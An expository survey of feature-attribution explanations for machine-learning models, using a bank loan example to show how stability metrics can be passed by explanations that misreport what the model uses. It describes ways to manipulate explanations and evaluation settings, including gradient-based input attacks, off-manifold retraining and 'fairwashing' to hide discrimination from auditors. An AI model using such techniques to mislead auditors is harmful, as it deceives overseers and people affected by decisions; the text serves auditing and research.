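# Manipulated explanations of AI decisions that pass robustness tests but misreport how the model decides

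## What explanations report, and how their quality is measured

An explanation method reports why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. The most common kind is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input (a field on a form, a word, a pixel) by how much it contributed. People use these scores to debug models, to audit them for unfair treatment and to justify decisions to the people affected. But a model's owner, an outsider or ordinary optimisation can produce explanations that look sound and misreport what the model relies on. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 50 papers on attacks on explanations, defences against them and related attacks on fairness metrics. Some misleading explanations pass the usual checks because many checks measure whether an explanation is stable, and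 a stable explanation can still misreport how the model decides.

Suppose a bank's model decides loan applications from five fields: income, debt, age, years in current job and postcode. The bank refuses an applicant, and its letter gives low income as the cause. What would make that explanation true?

The explanation "refused because of low income" can mean that a higher income, with every other field unchanged, would have led to approval, or that the low income was enough for a refusal whatever the other fields held. The second reading can be true when the first is false. Suppose the model refuses anyone who earns under 30,000 or lives in one of ten listed postcodes, and this applicant meets both conditions. The low income is enough for the refusal, but raising it would not change the decision. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a loan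 applicant to make the point that if the person acts on the listed features, the output should change.

A third reading is about the world, that an applicant who earns more will get the loan. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list "Feature i caused the prediction" among claims that applied papers have made and that no standard attribution method supports without strong extra assumptions about how the data arose. Rerunning the model with a different income tests the model, but an applicant who really earns more may also have changed jobs, moved house or paid off debts, and the model uses those fields too.

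The letter may also be plainly false, giving income as the cause when the model based the refusal on postcode alone.

### The main explanation methods

In this part, $f$ is the model, $x$ is an input with $d$ features, and $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$. The formulas follow Sarpong and Commey.

The simplest method, input gradients, scores each feature by the slope of the output with respect to that feature at the exact input, $\phi_i = \partial f/\partial x_i$. This takes one backward pass through a neural network. The slope can be close to zero even for a feature that matters a lot. For $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the curve has flattened by $x = 1$, where the gradient is only 0.034.

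Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to $x$:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i f\bigl(z(t)\bigr)\, dt, \qquad z(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x$$

Here $z(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the line, and $\partial_i f$ is the slope in feature $i$ at that point. The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so in the example above, with a baseline of 0, the single feature gets the full 0.993. The scores depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), both features change along the line, and each gets 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), only $x_2$ changes, and the scores are (0, 1), which are equally correct relative to that baseline.

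Grad-CAM, a method for image networks, takes the grids of activations $A^k$ in a late layer and weights each one by $\alpha_k$, the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid. It then adds the weighted grids and keeps the positive part, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$, which it enlarges into a coarse heatmap over the picture.

LIME makes many altered copies of the input by switching features off at random, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores.

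SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when only the features in the set $S$ keep their values and the rest take values from some reference data. The score of feature $i$ is the amount it adds, averaged over every order in which the features could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

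An exact calculation needs $2^d$ values of $v$, which is generally out of reach above about 20 features, so software for arbitrary models samples.

LIME and KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, query the model on off-data inputs, meaning artificial inputs unlike any real case. For example, filling in the bank's missing fields from other people's records can produce a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job. This is a weakness because training did not constrain the model's output on such inputs, and an owner can make the model behave differently on them than on real ones. Integrated gradients can also query off-data inputs, since the line from an all-zero baseline to the real input may pass through inputs nobody would submit. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM use only the input itself. Some variants of SHAP keep the queries realistic by drawing the missing values from their distribution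 given the known ones, but this requires estimating that distribution.

Self-explaining models build the explanation into the prediction. In the kind most relevant here, a selector picks part of the input, such as a few words of a review, and a predictor computes the output from that part alone. The unselected words cannot reach the predictor, but the selector still reads the whole input, so the explanation may not show why it picked those words. Subhash and colleagues describe another kind that has the form of a linear model over interpretable concepts, but a neural network computes new coefficients for each input.

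### Faithfulness, plausibility and robustness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what the model's output depends on. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Explanation robustness, or stability, is how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

The bank that refuses on postcode alone can give an explanation that is plausible and robust but not faithful. A letter giving income as the cause is plausible, because income ought to matter to a lender. It is also robust if every applicant from the listed postcodes gets the same letter. It is not faithful, because the bank did not use income to decide. A letter giving postcode as the cause would be faithful, but the bank would find it much harder to defend.

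The same confusion affects image tests that compare a heatmap with a box a person drew around the object. These tests measure agreement with the person who drew the box. As Sarpong and Commey point out, a heatmap can match the box perfectly while the model relies on something outside it.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) argue in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* that explanations should be robust, meaning that an explanation of one input should roughly hold for very similar inputs. Otherwise, they argue, it gives a false sense of understanding. In their example, a standard image network (a ResNet) gave class probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307 to two pictures of a bull mastiff that were mostly indistinguishable to the eye. The gradient maps for the two pictures were remarkably different, which a user who saw only one map would not have known.

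But it is less clear that an explanation should be steadier than the model it explains. Subhash and colleagues note that if the model changes quickly around an input, a faithful explanation may have to change quickly too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the answer depends on the purpose. An engineer who is debugging may want to see every influence on the output, including erratic reliance on background noise. Someone studying the underlying phenomenon wants the features that the model uses consistently, and would accept, or even require, an explanation more robust than the model. However, such an explanation can leave out something the model did.

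### Measures of robustness

The local Lipschitz estimate of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, within a small distance $\epsilon$:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

Records made up of categories do not allow small continuous changes, so for these they take the maximum over real test records within $\epsilon$ of $x$, which is a weaker test but trivial to compute. They say that no single value is ideal, and they use the number only to compare methods.

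The continuous version requires a search for the worst neighbour. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 function calls per search, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP because they run slowly. A search that stops early can miss the worst case, so the reported figure is a lower bound on it, and a small number of calls makes an explainer look steadier than it is.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed maximum sensitivity, which drops the division:

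$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le r} \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|$$

Maximum sensitivity is at most $r$ times the local Lipschitz constant over the same neighbourhood. If an explanation's scores jump from one set of values to another over an arbitrarily short distance, the Lipschitz ratio has no upper limit, while maximum sensitivity is just the size of the jump. Gradients of common neural networks do jump like this, which is partly why Yeh and colleagues prefer their measure, maximum sensitivity.

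Top-$k$ overlap compares only which features score highest, not the sizes of their scores. If $S_x$ holds the $k$ highest-scoring features at $x$, the overlap is $|S_x \cap S_{x'}|/k$. Suppose the bank's top three reasons are income, debt and age, and a trivial edit to the form changes them to income, debt and postcode. The overlap is still 2/3, even though the reason that changed is the one an auditor would most want to know about.

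### Measures of faithfulness

All the measures above can be computed from explanations alone. Faithfulness measures compare an explanation with the model's behaviour, usually by changing the features the explanation highlights and running the model again.

Sufficiency and necessity both need a baseline $x_0$ to supply replacement values. Let $x_S$ be the input with the highlighted features $S$ kept and everything else reset to the baseline, and let $x_{\setminus S}$ be the input with only the highlighted features reset. Then

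$$\text{insufficiency} = |f(x) - f(x_S)|, \qquad \text{necessity} = |f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})|$$

An explanation scores well if it has low insufficiency, meaning the highlighted part alone preserves the output, and high necessity, meaning that changing the highlighted part alters the output. The literature often calls the necessity measure comprehensiveness.

The applicant with both a low income and a listed postcode shows why one of these measures is not enough. Let $f = 1$ stand for refusal, and let the baseline be an applicant with a good income and an unlisted postcode. For the explanation "income", keeping income and resetting the rest to the baseline still gives a refusal, so insufficiency is 0, the best possible score. Resetting income alone also gives a refusal, because of the postcode, so necessity is 0, the worst possible score. Both scores are correct because this applicant's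 low income is sufficient for a refusal but not necessary.

Deletion and insertion curves do not require a single cut-off. For deletion, the evaluator replaces features with baseline values one at a time, highest score first, and plots the model's output after each step. The output should fall fast, so a small area under the curve is good. Insertion starts from the baseline and adds the highest-scoring features first, and a large area is good. Both curves test the order of the features, not the size of their scores.

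The infidelity measure of Yeh and colleagues does test the sizes. It treats the scores as a forecast. For a random change $I$ to the input, the scores predict that the output will change by $I^{\top}\phi$, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Yeh and colleagues ran a small test of whether explanations with lower infidelity are more useful. They trained two models to tell birds from frogs, on pictures with a caption in one half. One model relied on the image and the other only on the caption. Sixteen people then had to work out from the explanations which half a model was using. They were right 47 per cent of the time with plain gradients (infidelity 0.55), 53 per cent with integrated gradients (0.35) and 88 per cent with the explanation that minimises infidelity (0.00).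 This is encouraging, but the test favoured the last explanation, because the researchers defined the changes $I$ as removing the left or the right half of the picture, which was exactly the distinction the participants had to draw.

These measures all run the model on altered inputs, which may fall outside the data distribution. The output can then drop mainly because the input is unusual, rather than because the feature was removed.

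### An explainer that is perfectly stable and always wrong

Suppose a model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ uses only the first feature, and its explainer returns (0, 1) for every input, giving all the credit to the second feature.

The explanation is the same for every input, so the local Lipschitz estimate is 0, maximum sensitivity is 0 at every radius, and the top-1 overlap is 1. These are the best possible scores on all three measures. The explanation is still wrong on every input, because $x_2$ never affects the output.

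Two correct explainers are useful for comparison. The first is the gradient, which is (1, 0) everywhere for this model. The second is integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0), which gives $(x_1, 0)$. This result varies with the input because the total credit to divide between the features varies. The table gives the results of all three explainers at the point (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0) and a small radius $r$.

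| Measure | Always (0, 1) | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate (low is stable) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Maximum sensitivity (low is stable) | 0 | 0 | $r$ |
| Top-1 overlap (high is stable) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Insufficiency (low is faithful) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Necessity (high is faithful) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Area under deletion curve (low is faithful) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
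| Area under insertion curve (high is faithful) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The stability rows do not distinguish the false explainer from the gradient, and in two of them the false explainer scores better than integrated gradients. Every faithfulness row detects the false explainer, as does infidelity. If $I_1$ and $I_2$ are independent with mean zero and variance 1, the false explainer has an infidelity of $\mathbb{E}[(I_2 - I_1)^2] = 2$ and the gradient has an infidelity of 0. An explainer that returned (0, 0), and so reported nothing, would score 1.

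Yeh and colleagues note that a constant explanation minimises sensitivity, whatever the model. They also found that a moderate amount of smoothing, which averages explanations over nearby inputs, often made explanations both more stable and more faithful to the model. For gradients on images of handwritten digits, smoothing cut maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. The infidelity figure is needed to tell that the smoothed explanation improved, because sensitivity would also be low if the explanation had drifted towards a meaningless constant.

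### Where an adversary can interfere

People would soon notice an explainer that gave everyone the same answer, but a real adversary has subtler options. Noppel and Wressnegger, in *SoK*, sort attacks by whether the adversary manipulates the input, the model or the whole system around them. Baniecki and Biecek also have separate categories for changes to the data that the explainer uses and changes to the explanation itself. An adversary can also manipulate the settings of the measures described above.

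| Place | Who could do it at the bank | Access it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Input | An applicant, a broker, a clerk who edits files | Control of some fields, plus the model's internals or repeated queries to find the right edit |
| Model | The bank, its software supplier, a contractor who trains the model | The weights, the training code or the training data |
| Reference data | Whoever draws the comparison sample for SHAP | A choice of records |
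| Explanation | Whoever runs the explanation software or writes the letters | Control of what the recipient gets |
| Metric settings | Whoever runs and reports the evaluation | A choice of baseline, radius, perturbation or $k$ |

An explanation-changing attack alters the input slightly so that the explanation changes but the prediction doesn't. An explanation-preserving attack changes the prediction while the explanation still looks normal. A broker might use the second kind to get a bad application approved without alerting the person who reviews the explanations. The earliest attacks followed the gradient of the explanation, which required access to the model's internals, but Baniecki and Biecek report later methods that don't need it. Noppel and Wressnegger write the limits on the adversary as constraints. The edit has to be small and may change only certain features. For example, an applicant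 can restate a debt but not a date of birth.

An adversary can retrain or replace the model so that its explanations mislead while it still passes functional tests. Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish two such tests. One requires the new model's accuracy to be within $\epsilon$ of the original's, and the other requires it to make the same decision as the original on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs. The difference is large in practice. Two models can be equally accurate but refuse different people, so an auditor who compares only accuracy would miss a swap that a case-by-case comparison would reveal. If the bank outsourced the training, the contractor could manipulate the model without the bank's knowledge. An outsider who can insert records into the training data may also be able to manipulate the model indirectly.

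SHAP scores an applicant's features by comparing the applicant with a sample of reference data, so the choice of sample can determine the scores. Suppose a model refuses applicants from certain postcodes, income has a slight effect, and every record in the sample comes from those postcodes. For an applicant who also lives in one of them, replacing their postcode with one from the sample never changes the model's output, so postcode scores exactly zero and income ranks first. The model itself is unchanged, so inspecting it would reveal no tampering.

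The bank can also leave the model and the data alone and change only the explanations people receive. A crude version gives "income" as the reason in every letter. A more careful adversary supplies a substitute explanation that still reproduces the model's decisions well, which Baniecki and Biecek list as trust manipulation. If income and postcode are correlated in the bank's data, a simple rule based on income may predict most of the refusals that postcode actually caused. Noppel and Wressnegger describe the same technique, using simple, unbiased models to stand in for a biased original. Presenting an unfair model through explanations that make it look fair is called fairwashing. It is easiest for whoever controls the entire system, which is usually the organisation under audit.

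**Metric settings.** In the earlier loan example, the model refuses on postcode alone and the false explanation is "income". To compute insufficiency, the evaluator keeps the applicant's income and takes everything else from a baseline applicant. If the baseline applicant lives in an unlisted postcode, the model approves and insufficiency is 1, which is correct for a false explanation. If the baseline applicant lives in a listed postcode, the model still refuses and insufficiency is 0, a perfect score. Infidelity can be manipulated in a similar way. If the random changes always shift $x_1$ and $x_2$ by the same amount, the explainer that always returns (0, 1) scores 0. Subhash and colleagues warn that the choice of baseline significantly affects these scores, but they do not document anyone exploiting this. The necessity measure gives some protection in the loan example, because resetting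 income does not change the refusal under either baseline, so the false explanation scores 0 for necessity both times.

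## What theory shows about stable but wrong explanations

The explainer that always returned (0, 1) did not use the model at all. Gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP do compute their scores from the model, but they can also be stable and wrong, because models with the same output on every real case can have very different gradients.

### How a gradient can turn while the output stays the same

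A bank could score an applicant's risk as the larger of two numbers, $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, where $x_1$ measures debt and $x_2$ measures insecure employment. An applicant at (1, 0.999) has a risk of 1 and a gradient of (1, 0), so a gradient-based explanation attributes the risk entirely to debt. Another applicant at (0.999, 1), only 0.0014 away, has the same risk but a gradient of (0, 1), so the explanation attributes it entirely to insecure employment.

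*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) explained this with differential geometry. All the inputs that share one output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface at every point. Where the surface bends sharply, moving along it turns the gradient sharply, and the explanation with it, while the output stays the same. In the bank's model, the contour for a risk of 1 has a right-angled corner at (1, 1).

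Curvature measures how fast the perpendicular turns per unit of distance along the surface. A circle of radius $R$ has curvature $1/R$, so on a circle of radius 0.01 a move of just 0.016 turns the perpendicular by 90 degrees. Dombrowski and colleagues look only at the gradient's direction, $n(x) = \nabla f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|$. For two inputs $p$ and $p_0$ with the same output, they prove that

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d(p, p_0)$$

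Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in the neighbourhood, and $d$ is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the inputs. $C$ is a constant that depends on the network's weights, and $\beta$ describes how sharply the network's units switch on. The theorem requires the surface to be in one piece within the neighbourhood and the gradient's length to stay above some positive minimum. The minimum is necessary because a tiny change in a nearly zero gradient can reverse its direction.

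The inequality is an upper limit, so high curvature allows the explanation to turn but doesn't guarantee it. The distance $d$ is measured along the surface, not in a straight line. On a folded surface, two inputs that look nearly identical can be far apart by this measure, so the inequality allows them to have very different explanations.

$\beta$ matters because of the network's activation function. Most image networks use ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope jumps at zero, so a ReLU network consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. Softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$, is a rounded version of ReLU. Its second derivative never exceeds $\beta/4$, so a smaller $\beta$ makes the corners gentler and tightens the upper bound on how far the explanation can change.

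The bank's model can be written as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Replacing ReLU with softplus at $\beta = 1$ changes the gradient to (0.50025, 0.49975) for one applicant and (0.49975, 0.50025) for the other, so they now get practically the same explanation. But that explanation describes a different function, which gives both applicants a risk of 1.69 instead of 1.

Neither explanation is clearly better for the applicant at (1, 0.999). The softened explanation gives employment almost half the credit, but more secure employment alone would leave this applicant's risk at 1. The original explanation gives debt all the credit, but cutting debt by 0.1 would lower the risk by only 0.001.

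Dombrowski and colleagues also showed that an attacker can exploit the curvature of real networks. For each of six explanation methods they took 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and a standard network, VGG-16. They used the explanation of one photograph as a target $h^t$ and altered the other photograph by gradient descent to minimise

$$\|h(x + \delta) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x + \delta) - f(x)\|^2$$

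where $h$ is the explanation map, $\delta$ is the alteration and $\gamma$ sets how much weight the output gets. ReLU has a second derivative of zero almost everywhere, which gives the search no direction to follow, so they searched with softplus and then tested the finished image on the original network. The alterations were hardly visible, the predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. A picture of a dog ended up with the explanation of a picture of a cat. In another case the heatmap spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". The attack also worked on three other network designs.

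The theorem covers only the gradient method. Some of the six methods pass relevance backwards through the network by other rules, and for those the link to curvature is a plausible guess that the experiments support. Dombrowski and colleagues suggested computing explanations with softplus at a $\beta$ of about 1 while still using the original network for predictions. Training methods can also reduce the network's own curvature.

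### The same decisions with a different explanation

A model with no curvature at all can still have a misleading explanation. Let $g$ be an applicant's sex, coded 0 or 1, and let $p$ be a proxy that equals $g$ in every record the bank has. Consider the family of models

$$f(g, p) = g + c\,(p - g)$$

For every real applicant $p - g = 0$, so the bank can choose any value of $c$ without changing the model's outputs or its decisions. The gradient is $(1 - c,\ c)$, which gives sex all the credit at $c = 0$ and none at $c = 1$. For a given $c$, the gradient is the same at every input, so each of these explanations gets a perfect score for stability.

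Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved a general version in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. They assume that real data lie on a smooth surface of $d$ dimensions inside an input space of $D$ dimensions, with $d$ much smaller than $D$. Photographs are the usual example, since almost every random grid of pixels looks like static. Training on real data determines how the output changes along the surface, but not how it changes in the $D - d$ directions off it. So for any model and any target explanation, there is another model that gives exactly the same outputs on the surface but has an explanation close to the target. After rescaling, the mean squared error between that explanation and the target is at most $d/D$. Their theorem covers gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and one version of relevance propagation.

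The bound is weak for the two-feature bank, where $d/D$ is 1/2. The data don't determine how the score is split between sex and proxy, but they require the two scores to sum to 1, so the bank could not produce an explanation of (0, 0). For images with thousands of pixels and few real directions of variation, the data determine very little of the explanation.

Anders and colleagues describe a bank's loan model that weights gender at 0.9 and income at 0.1, so its gradient makes the discrimination obvious. The bank then adds taxes paid as a third field, which in the example is always 0.4 times income. It also adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score before the final step, a term that is zero for every real applicant. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, so the financial weights are now much larger than the unchanged gender weight. A careful auditor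 might notice that the income and tax contributions almost cancel out, but a chart of absolute values would hide this.

For neural networks, Anders and colleagues could not write down the manipulated model directly, so they trained one to match both the original's outputs and a target explanation, a heatmap in the shape of the number 42. On three standard image datasets, the explanations had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target (1 is a perfect match), and accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. The result also held on test images outside the training data. So the manipulation doesn't depend on the exact equalities in the loan example, at least when the owner can retrain the model.

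At $c = 1$, the explanation (0, 1) is true of the function. The model is $f = p$, so it does not use the applicant's sex, and changing $g$ with $p$ held fixed has no effect. The explanation passes the stability tests and also the sufficiency and necessity tests, which the constant explainer failed.

It would be false to conclude that sex had no bearing on who got a loan. The model with $c = 1$ refuses exactly the same people as the model with $c = 0$, and everyone it refuses is of the same sex. The bank may have chosen $c$ because of what an auditor would see. An auditor can find out whether the two sexes fare differently by comparing their refusal rates, without using an explanation of the model.

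Some explanation methods describe the model's function, and others describe its behaviour on real cases. Sarpong and Commey note that, unless the features are independent, SHAP's results depend on whether it draws missing values directly from the reference data or from their distribution given the known values. The table shows both versions for an applicant with $g = p = 1$, where half of the reference records are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1).

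| Method | Score for sex | Score for proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $1 - c$ | $c$ |
| SHAP, missing values straight from reference data | $(1 - c)/2$ | $c/2$ |
| SHAP, missing values given the known ones | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Gradient projected onto the data surface | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last row shows the remedy that Anders and colleagues propose. They keep only the part of the gradient that lies along the data surface, where the original and manipulated models have to agree. In their loan example, the projected weights are about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes, both before and after the manipulation. The projection requires estimating the data surface, and this took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for one image dataset.

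This manipulation doesn't affect the two methods whose scores don't depend on $c$, but at $c = 1$ they give half the credit to a field that the function never uses. They also cannot distinguish a bank that built its model on sex and disguised it from a bank that never collected data on sex and used $p$ for some other reason, because the two banks' models are the same on real applicants.

A proxy in a real dataset won't match sex perfectly. If $p$ and $g$ differ in 2 per cent of records, changing $c$ from 0 to 1 can change the output for at most those records. An auditor who tolerates a small rate of disagreement between an old model and a new one would accept the swap.

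Every value of $c$ fits the data equally well, so ordinary training has to settle on one even if nobody chooses it deliberately. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are collinear (strongly correlated with each other), no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete. "Stable" means the ranking survives retraining with a different random seed, which is different from surviving small changes to the input. "Complete" means the ranking contains no ties. If two equally good models rely on two collinear features in opposite orders, a complete ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them. Caraker and colleagues checked this proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

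They also found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They analyse gradient boosting, which builds a model out of many small decision trees. If two features have a correlation of $\rho$, they calculate that the one the trees happen to use first gets $1/(1 - \rho^2)$ times as much credit as the other, or about 5.3 times as much at a correlation of 0.9. An auditor who asks whether a model relies more on sex or on its proxy may therefore get an answer that depends on the random seed.

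Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP scores over 25 or more retrained models and reporting a tie where the features are interchangeable. This gives a fair picture of what the data support, but the bank uses a single model to refuse people, and that model may rely on only one of the tied features.

### Smoothing, and the scale an explanation describes

SmoothGrad makes explanations steadier by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the gradients:

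$$\phi(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_i)$$

With enough samples, the result is the gradient of a blurred copy of the model, in which each output is an average of the original model's outputs for nearby inputs. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that replacing ReLU with softplus in a single-layer network amounts to the same operation, with nearly normally distributed noise. In deeper networks, they found that the two techniques produce similar-looking maps.

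In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* (2023), Tan and Tian proved that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model automatically has robust explanations. If a model is not robust, blurring it with a kernel (a weighting over nearby inputs) gives strictly more robust explanations. But an explanation can become less faithful as it becomes more robust, and they proved that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad. Experiments with six explanation methods on four kinds of network supported the theory.

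A one-feature model makes the trade-off concrete:

$$f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + 5\cos(50x)$$

This function is a steady upward slope with a small, fast ripple. At $x = 0$ the gradient is 6. SmoothGrad with normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the ripple's part of the gradient by $e^{-(50\sigma)^2/2}$. At $\sigma = 0.1$ that factor is about 0.000004, so SmoothGrad gives a slope of almost exactly 1. The smoothed gradient is also far more stable, changing by at most 0.001 per unit of $x$, compared with up to 250 for the raw gradient.

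Either slope can be used to forecast how the output will change when $x$ rises from 0.

| Rise in $x$ | Actual change in output | Forecast from slope 6 | Forecast from slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.058 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.974 | 6 | 1 |

The raw gradient is accurate for tiny changes in $x$ but badly wrong for large ones, which the smoothed slope predicts correctly. Because the smoothed slope misses the ripple, it can even have the wrong sign for tiny changes. At $x = 0.063$, the true slope is −4 and raising $x$ by 0.01 lowers the output by 0.038, but SmoothGrad still gives a slope of 1.

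The scale an explanation should describe depends on who will use it. An applicant who wants to know what to do next needs it to cover changes they could realistically make, which are more likely to be a few thousand in income than a few pence. An engineer debugging the model needs to see the ripple. The stability score can't be used to choose the scale, because it always improves with more blurring. If the bank chooses $\sigma$, it also chooses which of the model's behaviours people hear about.

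The ripple can reflect how the network decides, so a user may not always want to remove it. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels. A smoothed explanation then describes a surrogate model that lacks this reliance, and the researchers define and measure the resulting "explanation gap" for several methods. A stable heatmap over the whole object could hide that the network's decision depended on a handful of pixels.

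Part of the disagreement about the trade-off comes from the definition of faithfulness. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) shows that Tan and Tian's faithfulness measure is equivalent to matching the model's gradient when the noise is normal and similarity is measured by ordinary distance. The raw gradient is perfectly faithful by definition under that standard, so smoothing can only reduce faithfulness. A standard based on larger changes to the input could favour the smoothed explanation, as the table shows for a rise of 1.

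Tadesse and colleagues conclude that the right balance between faithfulness and robustness depends on the task. They cite user studies in which people audited models better with faithful explanations but reasoned better about what would happen in a new case with robust ones. They propose stating how much weight each property gets, then computing the best explanation for those weights. This at least makes the choice explicit, whereas SmoothGrad sets the balance indirectly, through a noise setting whose effect is hard to predict.

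### The case that stable explanations tend to be faithful

There is also a good argument that too much sensitivity makes an explanation less faithful. In the ripple model, raising $x$ by 1 from either $x = 0$ or $x = 0.063$ adds about 1 to the output, but the raw gradients at those points are 6 and −4. If a large change has nearly the same effect at two inputs, explanations that differ this much can't both predict that effect well, and here neither does.

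Yeh and colleagues made this argument precise by working out which explanation has the lowest possible infidelity for a given distribution of random changes $I$:

$$\phi^*(x) = \Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[I I^{\top}\bigr]\Bigr)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[I I^{\top}\, \mathrm{IG}(x, I)\bigr]$$

where $\mathrm{IG}(x, I)$ is the average gradient on the straight line between $x - I$ and $x$. The best explanation is thus itself a kind of smoothing, with the changes of interest setting its width. As single-feature changes shrink towards zero, it becomes the plain gradient. If the changes are normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature, a short calculation shows that it is exactly SmoothGrad with the same $\sigma$.

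This largely reconciles the two sides. In the ripple model at $x = 0$, with changes of standard deviation 0.1, the raw slope of 6 has an infidelity of 0.255 and the smoothed slope of 1 has an infidelity of 0.005. With changes of standard deviation 0.01, the infidelity is 0.00005 for the raw slope and 0.002 for the smoothed slope. Smoothing up to roughly the scale of the changes that matter makes the explanation more faithful, but further smoothing reduces its faithfulness.

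Yeh and colleagues saw this pattern on images of handwritten digits, where infidelity fell and then rose as they widened the smoothing radius. Their theoretical guarantee that smoothing reduces infidelity holds only under certain assumptions. They also found that training a network to resist adversarial inputs lowered both sensitivity and infidelity. Subhash and colleagues take this as a sign that the two properties need not conflict, although such training changes the model as well as the explanation.

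*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a position paper by Lee, Liu and colleagues, makes a broader version of the argument. They argue that an interpretation that still holds when the inputs change should help uncover the real causes of a model's output, because an accidental pattern would tend to break down. They don't prove this, and their idea of robustness is much stronger than a low Lipschitz estimate. It includes inputs unlike the training data, where a false account of the model has more chances to fail.

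Lee and colleagues accept that reproducibility is necessary but not sufficient, and their own example shows why the weaker kind of stability isn't enough. In a translation model's training data, all the doctors are male and there are no other men. One of the model's neurons is active whenever it translates "doctor" into a masculine Spanish noun. The neuron might detect the profession, which would suggest a biased model, or it might detect that the person is male. Both explanations fit every input similar to the training data, so only a different kind of input, such as a sentence about a female doctor, can distinguish them.

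The same is true of sex and its proxy in the bank example, since no real record separates them. Stability is useful evidence that an explanation isn't mostly noise, but a competent adversary would choose one that consistently gives the wrong reason for the model's decisions.

### What attribution scores cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. The limit applies even when nobody has manipulated anything. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. (Caraker and colleagues use "complete" to mean a ranking without ties.) A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients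 have both properties, which is why many people prefer them to plain gradients.

A single feature is enough to see the problem. Take $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0, and compare three models:

- $f_1(x) = x$, which rises steadily.
- $f_2(x) = 3x$ up to 0.5 and $2 - x$ after that, which is falling at $x = 1$.
- $f_3(x) = 2x$ up to 0.5 and 1 after that, which is flat at $x = 1$.

All three go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Completeness requires a score of 1 for each, so SHAP and integrated gradients give all three the same explanation. If $x$ is income and the output is the chance of approval, more income would help the applicant under $f_1$, hurt under $f_2$ and make no difference under $f_3$. The plain gradient distinguishes them, with values of 1, −1 and 0. The problem extends to models with many features because, by linearity, adding separate functions of other features leaves this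 feature's score unchanged.

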